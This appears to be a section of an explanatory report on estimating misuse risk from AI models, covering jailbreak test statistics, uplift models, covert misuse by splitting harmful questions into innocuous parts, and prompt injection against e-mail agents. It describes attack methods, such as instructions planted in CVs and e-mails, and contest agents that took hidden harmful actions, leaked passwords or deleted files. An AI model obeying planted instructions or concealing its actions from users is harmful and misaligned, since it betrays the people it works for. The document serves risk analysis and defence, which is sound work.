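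Biroli checked forecasts from up to 100 random changes against runs with 10,000, and the forecasts held. This favours the trap model, because the test is harder than forecasting from 100 to 1,000. But it covers five small open-weight models, and most of the runs added noise directly to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which attackers cannot do to a model that its developer hosts. Neither theory covers attackers who learn from their failures.

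For the public chat assistant, the dispute may matter less than it seems. Suppose the developer bans any account after 20 suspicious requests. In the example with a 1% average chance of success per try, 18% of requests succeed within 20 tries if they are all equally hard, and 16% if their difficulty varies. The theories' predictions differ substantially only at numbers of tries that a well-monitored account would never reach. An attacker can reach those numbers by opening hundreds of accounts, or by downloading an open-weight model, where nobody limits the number of tries.

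## How do test results become an estimate of harm?

A jailbreak test measures how often, or how soon, an attacker gets an answer. A hazard analysis also has to estimate how much harm follows, which depends on what the attacker does with the answer. Most people who get past a chat assistant's safeguards never harm anyone, and a few of those who want to would succeed without it. The developer therefore needs to know the uplift, the extra harm that happens because the assistant is available.

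*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through how an imaginary developer could turn test results into an estimate of harm. The safety case makes a single claim, that the developer's assistant adds no more than a threshold amount T of expected harm. It covers only novice attackers, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that take more than two weeks.

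### Hours per request

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-team members then try to get answers, in any order and any wording, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each red-team member, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent. If someone found a universal jailbreak after 40 hours, their curve would be flat until then and climb steeply afterwards.

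Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers stronger than real novices. The grader tells testers whether an answer was good enough, as in Anthropic's public test. Testers can use anything a novice could get, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The developer pays them according to their results, replaces contractors who do badly, and makes sure none own shares in the company, since a shareholder might want the model to pass.

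Account bans need their own test. If the developer banned its testers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. So the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds hours to their total time. A second team works out how many hours to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

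Patching causes a similar problem. The imaginary developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has detected. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, while a novice could use only a few answers a day. The test therefore applies a patch after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

### How long a novice keeps trying

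The next step is to turn those hours into harm, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. It needs two more curves. The time-cost curve, p(t), is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the novice puts in an amount of time t. The willingness-to-pay distribution, f(t), is the share of novices who give up after t. If novices make a attempts a year and each success does D dollars of damage, the yearly risk is:

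R = a × D × Σ p(t) × f(t), summed over all durations t

Experts estimate one time-cost curve for a world without the assistant and another for an assistant with no safeguards. The safeguards then stretch the second curve. Suppose a novice sends Q requests a month to an unprotected assistant, so r requests take r/Q months. With safeguards, the same requests take an additional time E(r), which comes from the red team's results:

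p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

The novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

In an invented example, 100 novices a year use the public chat assistant to try to break into a company's network, and each success costs the company $1 million. A novice works 160 hours a month and would send 20 requests in that time. The red team needs five hours per fulfilled request. Its members would also have lost their accounts after every tenth request, and the second team finds that replacing an account takes 30 hours, which adds three hours per request. Twenty requests therefore take an extra 160 hours, so a month's progress takes two months.

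| Novice gives up after | Number of novices | Success rate with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 months | 10 | 4% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.7 | 7.2 | 1.6 |

The last column takes its success rates from the unprotected curve at half the time, with a rate of zero at half a month. The uplift is 0.9 successes, or $0.9 million a year, compared with $6.5 million without safeguards. The safeguards remove about 86% of the added harm without making any request impossible, because most novices give up before the delay is over. If every novice were willing to try for twice as long, the number of successes would return to 7.2.

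The formula can give a negative uplift when safeguards are very strong. If E(r) is large enough, the safeguarded curve drops below the curve for no assistant, as though the assistant were protecting the company by wasting attackers' time. A real novice would eventually stop using the assistant, so it makes sense to use whichever curve is higher.

### After a jailbreak gets out

This estimate describes the safeguards as they were when tested. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working after release and promises to correct any dangerous change within a month, restricting access to the assistant if necessary.

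Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case to see whether a month is fast enough. Novices start their attempts at random times. Then a universal jailbreak becomes available and the safeguards stop working entirely. Each novice keeps the progress made so far and continues at the speed possible without safeguards. In the invented example, a novice two months in has made one month's worth of progress. Two more months would normally bring the total to two months' worth, but with the safeguards gone they bring it to three.

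In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who responds within one month has two months to spare. The three months depend on the example settings, and the paper calls the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The risk takes months to cross the threshold because they assume a novice needs months of work to cause large-scale harm. That seems reasonable for growing a pathogen, which they appear to have had in mind, but much less so for a break-in. They say that responding within a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such threats as an open problem.

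### Which assumption fails first

The uplift model rests on six assumptions, and the simulation adds three more. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the first six are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing pessimistic values.

| Assumption | Where it looks weak |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in under two weeks | Break-ins |
| The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | After news stories and published jailbreaks |
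| Attempts are independent | When attackers share techniques |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | If it also draws in new attackers or helps them choose richer targets |
| Novices send the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | If they reword or split up their requests |
| Novices gain nothing from sending more than a fixed number of requests a day | If software sends the requests and uses the answers |
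| After a jailbreak, the assistant is as helpful as an unprotected one | Probably errs on the safe side, since jailbreaks can make answers worse |
| A novice's progress depends only on the chance of success so far and on the assistant | If a novice has to start again after a mistake |
| A published jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, or when | As soon as somebody publishes one |

The last assumption would probably fail first, because copyists arrive during the very period being simulated. If the 100 attempts a year in the invented example became 400 while the safeguards were down, the expected number of successes would be 28.8 a year instead of 7.2. The risk would also cross the threshold sooner, so the developer could no longer count on three months.

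Raising a, the number of attempts, doesn't fully solve this, because the formula uses the same a with and without the assistant. Raising it to 400 therefore also quadruples the estimated harm that novices would cause without help. The formula needs one a for a world without the assistant and a larger one for the weeks after a release.

The safety case also claims that the assistant can add serious harm only by the one route the experts studied. No calculation supports this claim, which rests on the experts' judgement of what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues say their approach gets harder to justify when there are many routes to harm, as there are for cyberattacks.

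### Fifty steps in a row

Sharma and colleagues have a simpler way to get from tests to harm, in an appendix to their paper on Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that bug hunters attacked for two months. They imagine a scientific process with N steps, all of which must succeed. A novice completes a step 95% of the time if the assistant's answer is as detailed as an unprotected model's, and 50% of the time if it has half the detail. Their most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a full answer at each step and a 40% chance of half an answer. The chance of completing a step is then:

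0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

For a process of 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, without the filters and 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%, with them, a reduction of about 36,000 times. Sharma and colleagues simulated the process, took the median, and report a reduction of about 100,000 times.

This multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, so a novice who gets a full answer at step 12 is no more likely to get one at step 13. With a universal jailbreak the steps are not independent, because whoever has one gets a full answer at every step. The paper does not work out that case, but its numbers are enough to do so. If a novice's one jailbreak has a 60% chance of working on all 50 steps, and otherwise gives half an answer every time, the chance of success is 0.6 × 7.7%, or 4.6%, because a novice with 50 half answers almost never succeeds. The average quality of the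 answers is the same as before, but the filters now make the attack only 1.7 times less likely to succeed.

Only the first row of this table comes from the paper, and the others change one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Success without filters | Success with filters | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 independent steps | 7.7% | 0.0002% | About 36,000 times |
| The jailbreak works on every step or on none | 7.7% | 4.6% | 1.7 times |
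| One novice in 100 has a universal jailbreak, and the others face independent steps | 7.7% | 0.08% | About 100 times |
| Independent steps, with a second try at any step that fails | 88% | 6.6% | 13 times |
| 5 independent steps | 77% | 27% | 2.9 times |

In the third row, the 99 novices without a universal jailbreak contribute almost nothing, so the result is essentially 1% of 7.7%. For a long process, the important number is the chance that an attacker has a universal jailbreak, and the filters' performance on separate questions hardly matters. The developer has to estimate that chance from red-team hours, and one participant found such a jailbreak in one week of public testing.

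Retries matter nearly as much (fourth row). A novice who notices that a step has failed can ask again, and one retry at each step raises the success rate with the filters from 0.0002% to 6.6%. Some failures are hard to notice or use up scarce materials, so the real figure would depend on the process.

Dependence between steps can also lower the attacker's estimated chance of success. If the filters always hold back detail on the same 20 steps and never on the other 30, that chance is 0.95^30 × 0.5^20, or about 0.00002%, a tenth of the figure for independent steps. This pattern is plausible for an attacker without a universal jailbreak, because the testers' questions varied a lot in difficulty.

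Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and list independence among its simplifications. They also point out that real novices can recover from some errors, and that 60% is the best result of more than a hundred participants. They designed the filters specifically to stop universal jailbreaks, so the all-or-nothing row describes what happens when the filters fail at their main purpose. The reduction of five orders of magnitude comes almost entirely from the independence assumption, but readers could easily quote it without these caveats.

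### Requests that look harmless

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. In January 2025 a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. He had used ChatGPT in his preparations, but according to press reports he asked about things like the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, not how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives this as an example of misuse through separate requests that each look harmless.

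To measure how far such requests can get, they needed questions that a weak model can't answer, that a well-guarded model refuses, and that a strong model could answer if it were willing. About 1% of the 4,800 questions they generated met all these conditions. They then compared three ways of getting answers to 50 biology questions: asking directly, using a jailbreak, and breaking each question into harmless-looking parts.

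| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Innocuous-looking parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

The covert approach made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. This is to be expected, because a model that refuses anything suspicious still answers questions that aren't suspicious. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses, and picking the right option is far from causing harm. None of these models is current, but better refusals alone would not close the gap, because the questions don't look suspicious.

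Filters have the same difficulty. Brown and colleagues measured the probability that a filter rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. An off-the-shelf filter scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the innocuous-looking parts. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

Judging users by their history instead of one request at a time improves detection. When a larger model reviewed each user's most suspicious requests, the score on the innocuous-looking parts rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but with the smaller filter it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Detection got worse as harmful requests made up a smaller share of what a user asked. This approach depends on linking all of a person's requests, which an attacker can prevent by using several accounts. False alarms also create work for the developer, who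 would have to clear about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker if one user in 100,000 were an attacker and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else.

The safety case of Clymer and colleagues partly allows for this, because their testers may break a request into parts. Any hours they spend doing this will show up in the curve. But the other term, the time lost to bans, mostly disappears, because innocuous-looking requests give the developer little reason to ban anyone. In the invented example, suppose splitting up a request takes an hour and never leads to a ban. A month's progress then takes 180 hours instead of 320. Drawing straight lines between the points of the unprotected curve gives about six successes a year, compared with 1.6 before and 7.2 with no safeguards.

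To make a safety case against misuse, a developer needs to pay testers for obtaining harmful information, even if they break no safeguard to get it. Covert misuse, which can succeed without a jailbreak, also belongs in a separate branch of a fault tree, because patching a jailbreak does not stop it.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

The red team supplies only E(r). The number of attempts, the damage and the time-cost curves have to come from elsewhere, usually from experts. For example, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cybercrime, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimated the yearly damage from each by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack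 does.

They represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. Each network starts with a score on a test of an AI model's hacking skill. The experts estimate how every factor would change if attackers had a model with that score. The estimates assume unrestricted access to the model, so they correspond to the unprotected column in the invented example. An analyst would still need something like Clymer and colleagues' E(r) to account for safeguards.

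Nine of the 43 human experts the researchers approached supplied the numbers for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed the results with each other and gave new estimates. Each expert had to give 50 such sets of estimates for a single scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and it alone supplied the estimates of AI's effect in the other eight.

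The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups' probabilities agreed to within 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. A few very high estimates from the human experts pulled their average above the middle half of the results. One expert, asked how much AI would raise a factor, gave a figure that was a third of the starting value.

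An average that depends on extreme values can also fall because experts give narrower ranges, even if they don't think the risk has changed. In two of the nine scenarios, the model estimated less harm with current AI than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the tools would hinder very skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than those for a world without AI. In an invented example, damage is $1 million with 90% probability and $100 million with 10%, so the average is $10.9 million. An expert who says "about $1 million" and leaves out the larger figure lowers the average by more than 90%.

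Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which seems a fair use.

### Experts who are wrong together

Treating the steps of an attack as independent also causes errors when analysts combine expert estimates. Suppose one expert thinks each step of a ten-step attack has a 90% chance of success, and another thinks 50%. Averaging their answers step by step gives 70% per step and 0.7^10, or 2.8%, for the whole attack. But the whole attack has a 35% chance of success if the first expert is right and a 0.1% chance if the second is. An analyst who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should estimate about 17%, six times as much.

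Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by drawing all the values in each simulation run from a single expert. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which also uses Bayesian networks, recommends combining experts' opinions on each uncertain quantity into one distribution. This is simpler, but it can lose the link between one expert's answers unless the network keeps it in some other way.

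Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption "rarely justified" and reports that participants in a workshop of 22 specialists identified it as a general weakness. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack become easier at once. Representing every link between parameters is laborious, since five parameters have ten pairs and ten parameters have 45. Modellers must also guess the strength of each link, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including the links.

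They suggest building several models with different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. The table of 50-step processes is a modest example, because the filters reduce the risk in every row, by factors ranging from 1.7 to 36,000. That is enough for a developer who only needs to decide whether to install the filters, but not for one who needs to show that the risk is below a threshold.

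### Working back from a threshold

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from a harm threshold and work out how strong safeguards must be to stay below it. They estimate the yearly harm from cybercrime for a model about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and compare it with $1 billion, the level of damage at which California's AI law treats an incident as catastrophic. They calculate that to stay below $1 billion, safeguards and access controls would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

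The 1.5% target assumes that the world loses $500 billion a year to cybercrime, an estimate with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the added harm scales with that estimate, this input alone could put the target anywhere from about 0.75% to 7.5%. The researchers say that most of the other inputs are their own guesses, and they neglect correlation between the stages of an attack. They also warn that the comparison with the legal figure is loose, because they estimate harm per year and the legal figure is for a single incident.

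Even inputs that come from tests have wide uncertainty ranges. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten tries, which is consistent with a true success rate from 3% to 56%. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to propose a number.

The 1.5% target refers to the total use that attackers get from the AI model, so it isn't comparable with a test in which filters let through 0.5% of attack prompts. A single shared jailbreak could restore that use for many attackers. The uplift model can't use such test percentages either, whether they come from Anthropic's filters or from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, because its input is hours per request.

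### Pass or fail

Developers can avoid most of these estimates by setting a pass-or-fail test. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies' own safety rules, does this for models that could give non-experts expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons. Before releasing such a model, the developer must verify that thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot find a universal jailbreak. It must also have identity checks, monitoring, and filters in place. According to the draft, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already taken precautions because their models might have reached the equivalent biological threshold.

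A pass-or-fail rule is useful because an outsider can check it and nobody has to guess how many people want to build a weapon. But a pass is weak evidence about the remaining risk, because testers could spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak even if the breach rate were high enough that attackers would probably find one soon after release. The rule also misses covert misuse, because getting the same information through innocuous-looking questions doesn't count as a universal jailbreak.

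## How is prompt injection analysed in AI agents?

The office assistant is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a mail program. An outsider can attack it by planting instructions in an e-mail. Unlike the novices in the uplift model, who want information from a chat assistant, this attacker wants the agent to do something and has no account to ban. An analysis of prompt injection therefore has to cover what the agent reads and what it is allowed to do, as well as how easily an attacker can fool the model.

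### An attacker without an account

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant can hide an instruction in his CV and get himself approved for interview without using the recruiter's system. Identity checks and bans greatly delay the novices in the uplift model, but they don't hinder this applicant, and a developer who bans the account where the odd behaviour appeared will lock out the recruiter.

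The baseline for measuring harm also changes. The developer of a chat assistant subtracts the harm that novices would do without it. Nearly all the harm from a hijacked office assistant is extra, because a filing system without one can't act on a message telling it to send the payroll to a stranger. The main exception is harm that an outsider could have caused by fooling an employee with much the same e-mail.

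A model can also get better at resisting planted instructions while getting worse at refusing malicious requests from its own users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, without Anthropic's extra production safeguards. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, but it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. A company choosing a model for its office assistant therefore can't learn much about resistance to prompt injection from jailbreak results.

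### Exposure, success and harm

The analyst needs three quantities. Exposure, n, is the number of hostile messages that the assistant reads in a year. Success, s, is the chance that it carries out the instructions in one of them. Harm, D, is the damage if it does. If every message has the same independent chance of working, then:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)^n

expected loss = P × D

(This counts a single loss, because a payroll that has leaked once can't leak much further.)

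The company has some control over exposure. Suppose outsiders send its employees 1,000 hostile e-mails a year. The spam filter stops 800, and employees ask the assistant to read half of the rest, so the assistant reads n = 100 hostile e-mails a year. If the assistant also browsed the web, every page it opened could add to n.

Developers and contest organisers have measured s many times, and the company can work out D by listing the files the assistant can open and the places it can send them. Hardly anyone publishes figures for n. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, the security company Snyk calls attack success rates its "empirical stand-in for likelihood", but they measure only s. An easily fooled model that reads only internal memos may be safer than a very resistant one that reads mail from strangers all day.

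### Few recorded incidents

Incident records should help estimate exposure, but there are few of them. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, published its latest list of the ten biggest risks in applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports OWASP's observation that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if the ranking had been based only on recorded incidents.

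OWASP argues that the incident count understates the risk of prompt injection because companies work hard to stop it, so few clear cases reach a public database. Advait Patel, who created one of OWASP's security tools, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that practitioners voted on what worries them, while the incident data record what has caused harm. He pointed out that misinformation has the opposite pattern, with many incidents and a low ranking.

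This may well be right, but the count would also be low if hardly anybody were attacking. The number of blocked attempts would help distinguish these explanations, since a company that stops fifty injections a month has real attackers, while one that has never stopped any may not be a target yet.

The gap may also exist because victims don't notice the attack, since an employee who reads a normal-looking summary of her inbox sees nothing to report. People may also file the cases under another category. OWASP lists the disclosure of sensitive information separately, in second place, and for that risk the votes and the incidents agree closely. If a planted e-mail makes the office assistant leak the payroll, the company may know only about the leak and record it as a disclosure.

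The best-described recent cases are demonstrations by researchers. In August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Adversa showed that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok give away users' chats and other personal information, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). Earlier that week, a similar attack had extracted a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a real product much like the office assistant. The researchers had told xAI in June, but the attack on Grok still worked when the reports came out in August. The same method was becoming less effective against Google's Gemini, and SecurityWeek reports that the researchers didn't know whether new filters or new model versions were responsible.

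These cases are good evidence that s isn't zero in products people use and that D can be serious, but they provide no evidence about n, because the researchers supplied the hostile page themselves. There is less evidence about real attackers. SecurityWeek has reported that injections tricked AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments, and that Google sees malicious injections increasing but still finds them unsophisticated.

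### A contest with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for s from a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. Competing for a share of $40,000, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

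Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as answering mail, fixing code or working through a web page. The participant controlled one piece of what the agent read. To win, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply. In one scenario, a user asks for the urgent messages in his inbox, and the planted text gets the agent to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. This attack sends nothing outside the company, so the check on outgoing messages, which blocked all three branches of the office assistant's fault tree, would miss it.

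Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is a current model.

These rates mostly count attacks that also stayed hidden, so they are too low for some hazards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid only about 24% of its harmful actions, so it must have taken them in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. For a leak, the analyst should use the rate of harmful actions, because the payroll has been sent out even if the assistant mentions it afterwards. The rate of hidden actions matters more for something like the missed deadline, where an employee who notices in time can undo the damage.

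In another way the contest was too easy, because participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. That seems fair for a stranger, who can't see the employee's inbox, but an outsider who has bought the same product can reconstruct much of the conversation. The bound also doesn't cover attackers who adjust their next message to the agent's last response.

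An earlier and larger Gray Swan contest had a similar success rate. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou) reports 60,000 violations, about one per 25 conversations, compared with one success per 31 attempts here. In some, agents posted passwords on social media or erased a user's home directory. Gray Swan relaunched its contests for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). More money should attract more effort, which will make the next results hard to compare with these.

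Developers publish few prompt injection results that can be compared. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends testing agents with adaptive attacks and repeated attempts, and reporting results for each task. VentureBeat compared what companies had published by mid-2026 and found that Anthropic gave results for four settings, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google had published nothing on injection for its Gemini 3 models.

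### From fifteen attacks to a thousand

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has more recent figures, also from outside the model developers. According to the news site iAfrica, the most resistant model was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which attackers compromised 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The least resistant was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks were all different.

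If each attack has the same independent chance of working, a 2.3% chance of at least one success in 15 attacks implies a success rate of about 0.16% per attack, and a 94.3% chance implies about 17%. Under the same assumption, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 1,000 hostile e-mails would get through against the best model.

Measurements at different numbers of tries can be used to check the assumption that tries are independent. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports such measurements for two Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports them for an older model, from a different Gray Swan test with stronger attacks.

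| Model | Success on one try | Number of tries | Success if tries were independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and by 100 tries it is far lower. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the easy targets break early and the hard ones remain. The contest data fit this. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or some 320 each. At a constant 0.5%, about seven scenarios would have survived by luck, but 24 did. (Participants chose where to spend their attempts, so some scenarios may have survived because few people tried them.)

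The Beta distribution used for jailbreaks can allow for this. Fitted to the two figures for Opus 5, it gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, whereas a constant 0.2% per try gives 86%. The 10% is uncertain because it comes from 15 tries, and rounding in the figures alone could put it anywhere from about 8% to more than 20%. It is best read as the chance that a company's particular set-up is breakable, which the company can't know in advance.

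The 79% figure may also be too low, because an outsider who has practised on their own copy of the assistant will send only the e-mail that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. For such an attacker, s is closer to 50% than to 0.16%.

Attackers can also share successful attacks. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, so a company that changes supplier after an incident may still be vulnerable to the same e-mail. Across the contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, much as Littlewood and colleagues expected for a stream of separate attackers. For some models, though, the success rate jumped when somebody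 found a widely reusable attack.

### The office assistant's numbers

We can now put these estimates into the formula, using invented numbers of e-mails. The payroll is still worth $400,000. If it is out of reach, the most valuable remaining file is worth $20,000. For strangers' e-mails, we use the tracker's constant rate, which is probably pessimistic.

| Situation | Hostile e-mails read per year | Success per e-mail | Chance of a leak | Damage | Expected loss |
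|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 100 | 0.16% | 14% | $400,000 | $57,000 |
| Worst model | 100 | 17% | Nearly 100% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Best model, ten times the hostile mail | 1,000 | 0.16% | 79% | $400,000 | $315,000 |
| Best model, reads only known senders | 10 | 0.16% | 1.5% | $400,000 | $6,200 |
| Best model, can't open the payroll | 100 | 0.16% | 14% | $20,000 | $2,900 |
| Best model, one attacker who has practised | 1 | 50% | 50% | $400,000 | $200,000 |

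Choosing the best model instead of the worst greatly reduces the loss at 100 e-mails, but most of that advantage is gone at 1,000. Letting the agent read e-mails only from known senders works well unless an attacker breaks into a customer's mailbox and sends e-mails from it. Removing the agent's access to the payroll caps the loss at $20,000 in every row, however many e-mails arrive and however good the attacker is.

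### Assuming that the attack works

The last point is the main argument for designing an agent on the assumption that injections will succeed. David C writes that the worst case for a system with tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He thinks developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website acts as a command to its database. He therefore wants ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. OWASP gives similar advice and moved "excessive agency", meaning too many tools and permissions, from sixth place to third in its ranking.

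David C quotes a rule from an online discussion that a model reading something from a party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger may send the company an e-mail but may not open its files, so the office assistant shouldn't be able to open them while it is reading a stranger's e-mail.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend a related approach, which keeps untrusted text away from the decisions about what the agent does next. The office assistant could have two models. One reads the mail and can only fill in a form with fields such as sender, date and subject. The other has the tools, takes instructions from the employee, and receives the form but never the e-mail. A planted instruction could put a wrong date in the form, but it couldn't add the step "send the payroll". The form has to be strict, because a free-text field would let the instruction through.

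The rule about privileges makes the assistant less useful. The person who proposed it acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as The Record reports. The limits affect the tasks that people most want to delegate. For example, a customer writes to ask for the latest version of her contract, and the employee would like the assistant to read the message, find the contract and send it. Under the rule, the assistant can't do all three.

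Suppose employees make 100 requests a day, and 15 of them combine a stranger's e-mail with a confidential file. If the restriction requires an employee to pick the file and press "send" for each of these, at two minutes a time, the company loses half an hour a day, or about 125 hours a year. At $60 an hour, that costs $7,500. The restriction reduces the loss from a successful attack from $400,000 to $20,000, so it pays for itself if the chance of a successful attack is above 2% a year. With the best model, that corresponds to about 13 hostile e-mails a year from strangers, or a 4% chance of one from an attacker who has practised. Most companies that publish their employees' addresses would probably expect more than that. A small firm whose assistant reads only mail from its own staff might reasonably skip the restriction.

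Models may, however, become resistant enough to make such limits unnecessary. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent. VentureBeat had reported a success rate of 31.5% per attempt for Opus 4.8 before the product's safeguards engaged, so part of the improvement may come from the safeguards. No successes in 129 scenarios is also consistent with a true rate of up to about one scenario in 43. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

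Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection, and a company will need that resistance for the harms that permissions can't prevent. An e-mail assistant that can't send, open or delete anything can still write a summary, and a planted instruction could make it leave out an e-mail about a contract deadline. For that hazard, the company has to rely on the model's resistance or on an employee who still checks the inbox.

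## How are newly found jailbreaks rated after release?

Developers don't find every jailbreak before releasing a model, so they also have to judge those found later. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government judged the same jailbreak on the same day and came to opposite conclusions. As a result, the public lost access to one of the most capable models for nearly three weeks, and AI companies began working on a common way to rate jailbreaks.

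### Three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Anthropic rates Mythos above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable's safeguards are meant to keep the public from using that ability.

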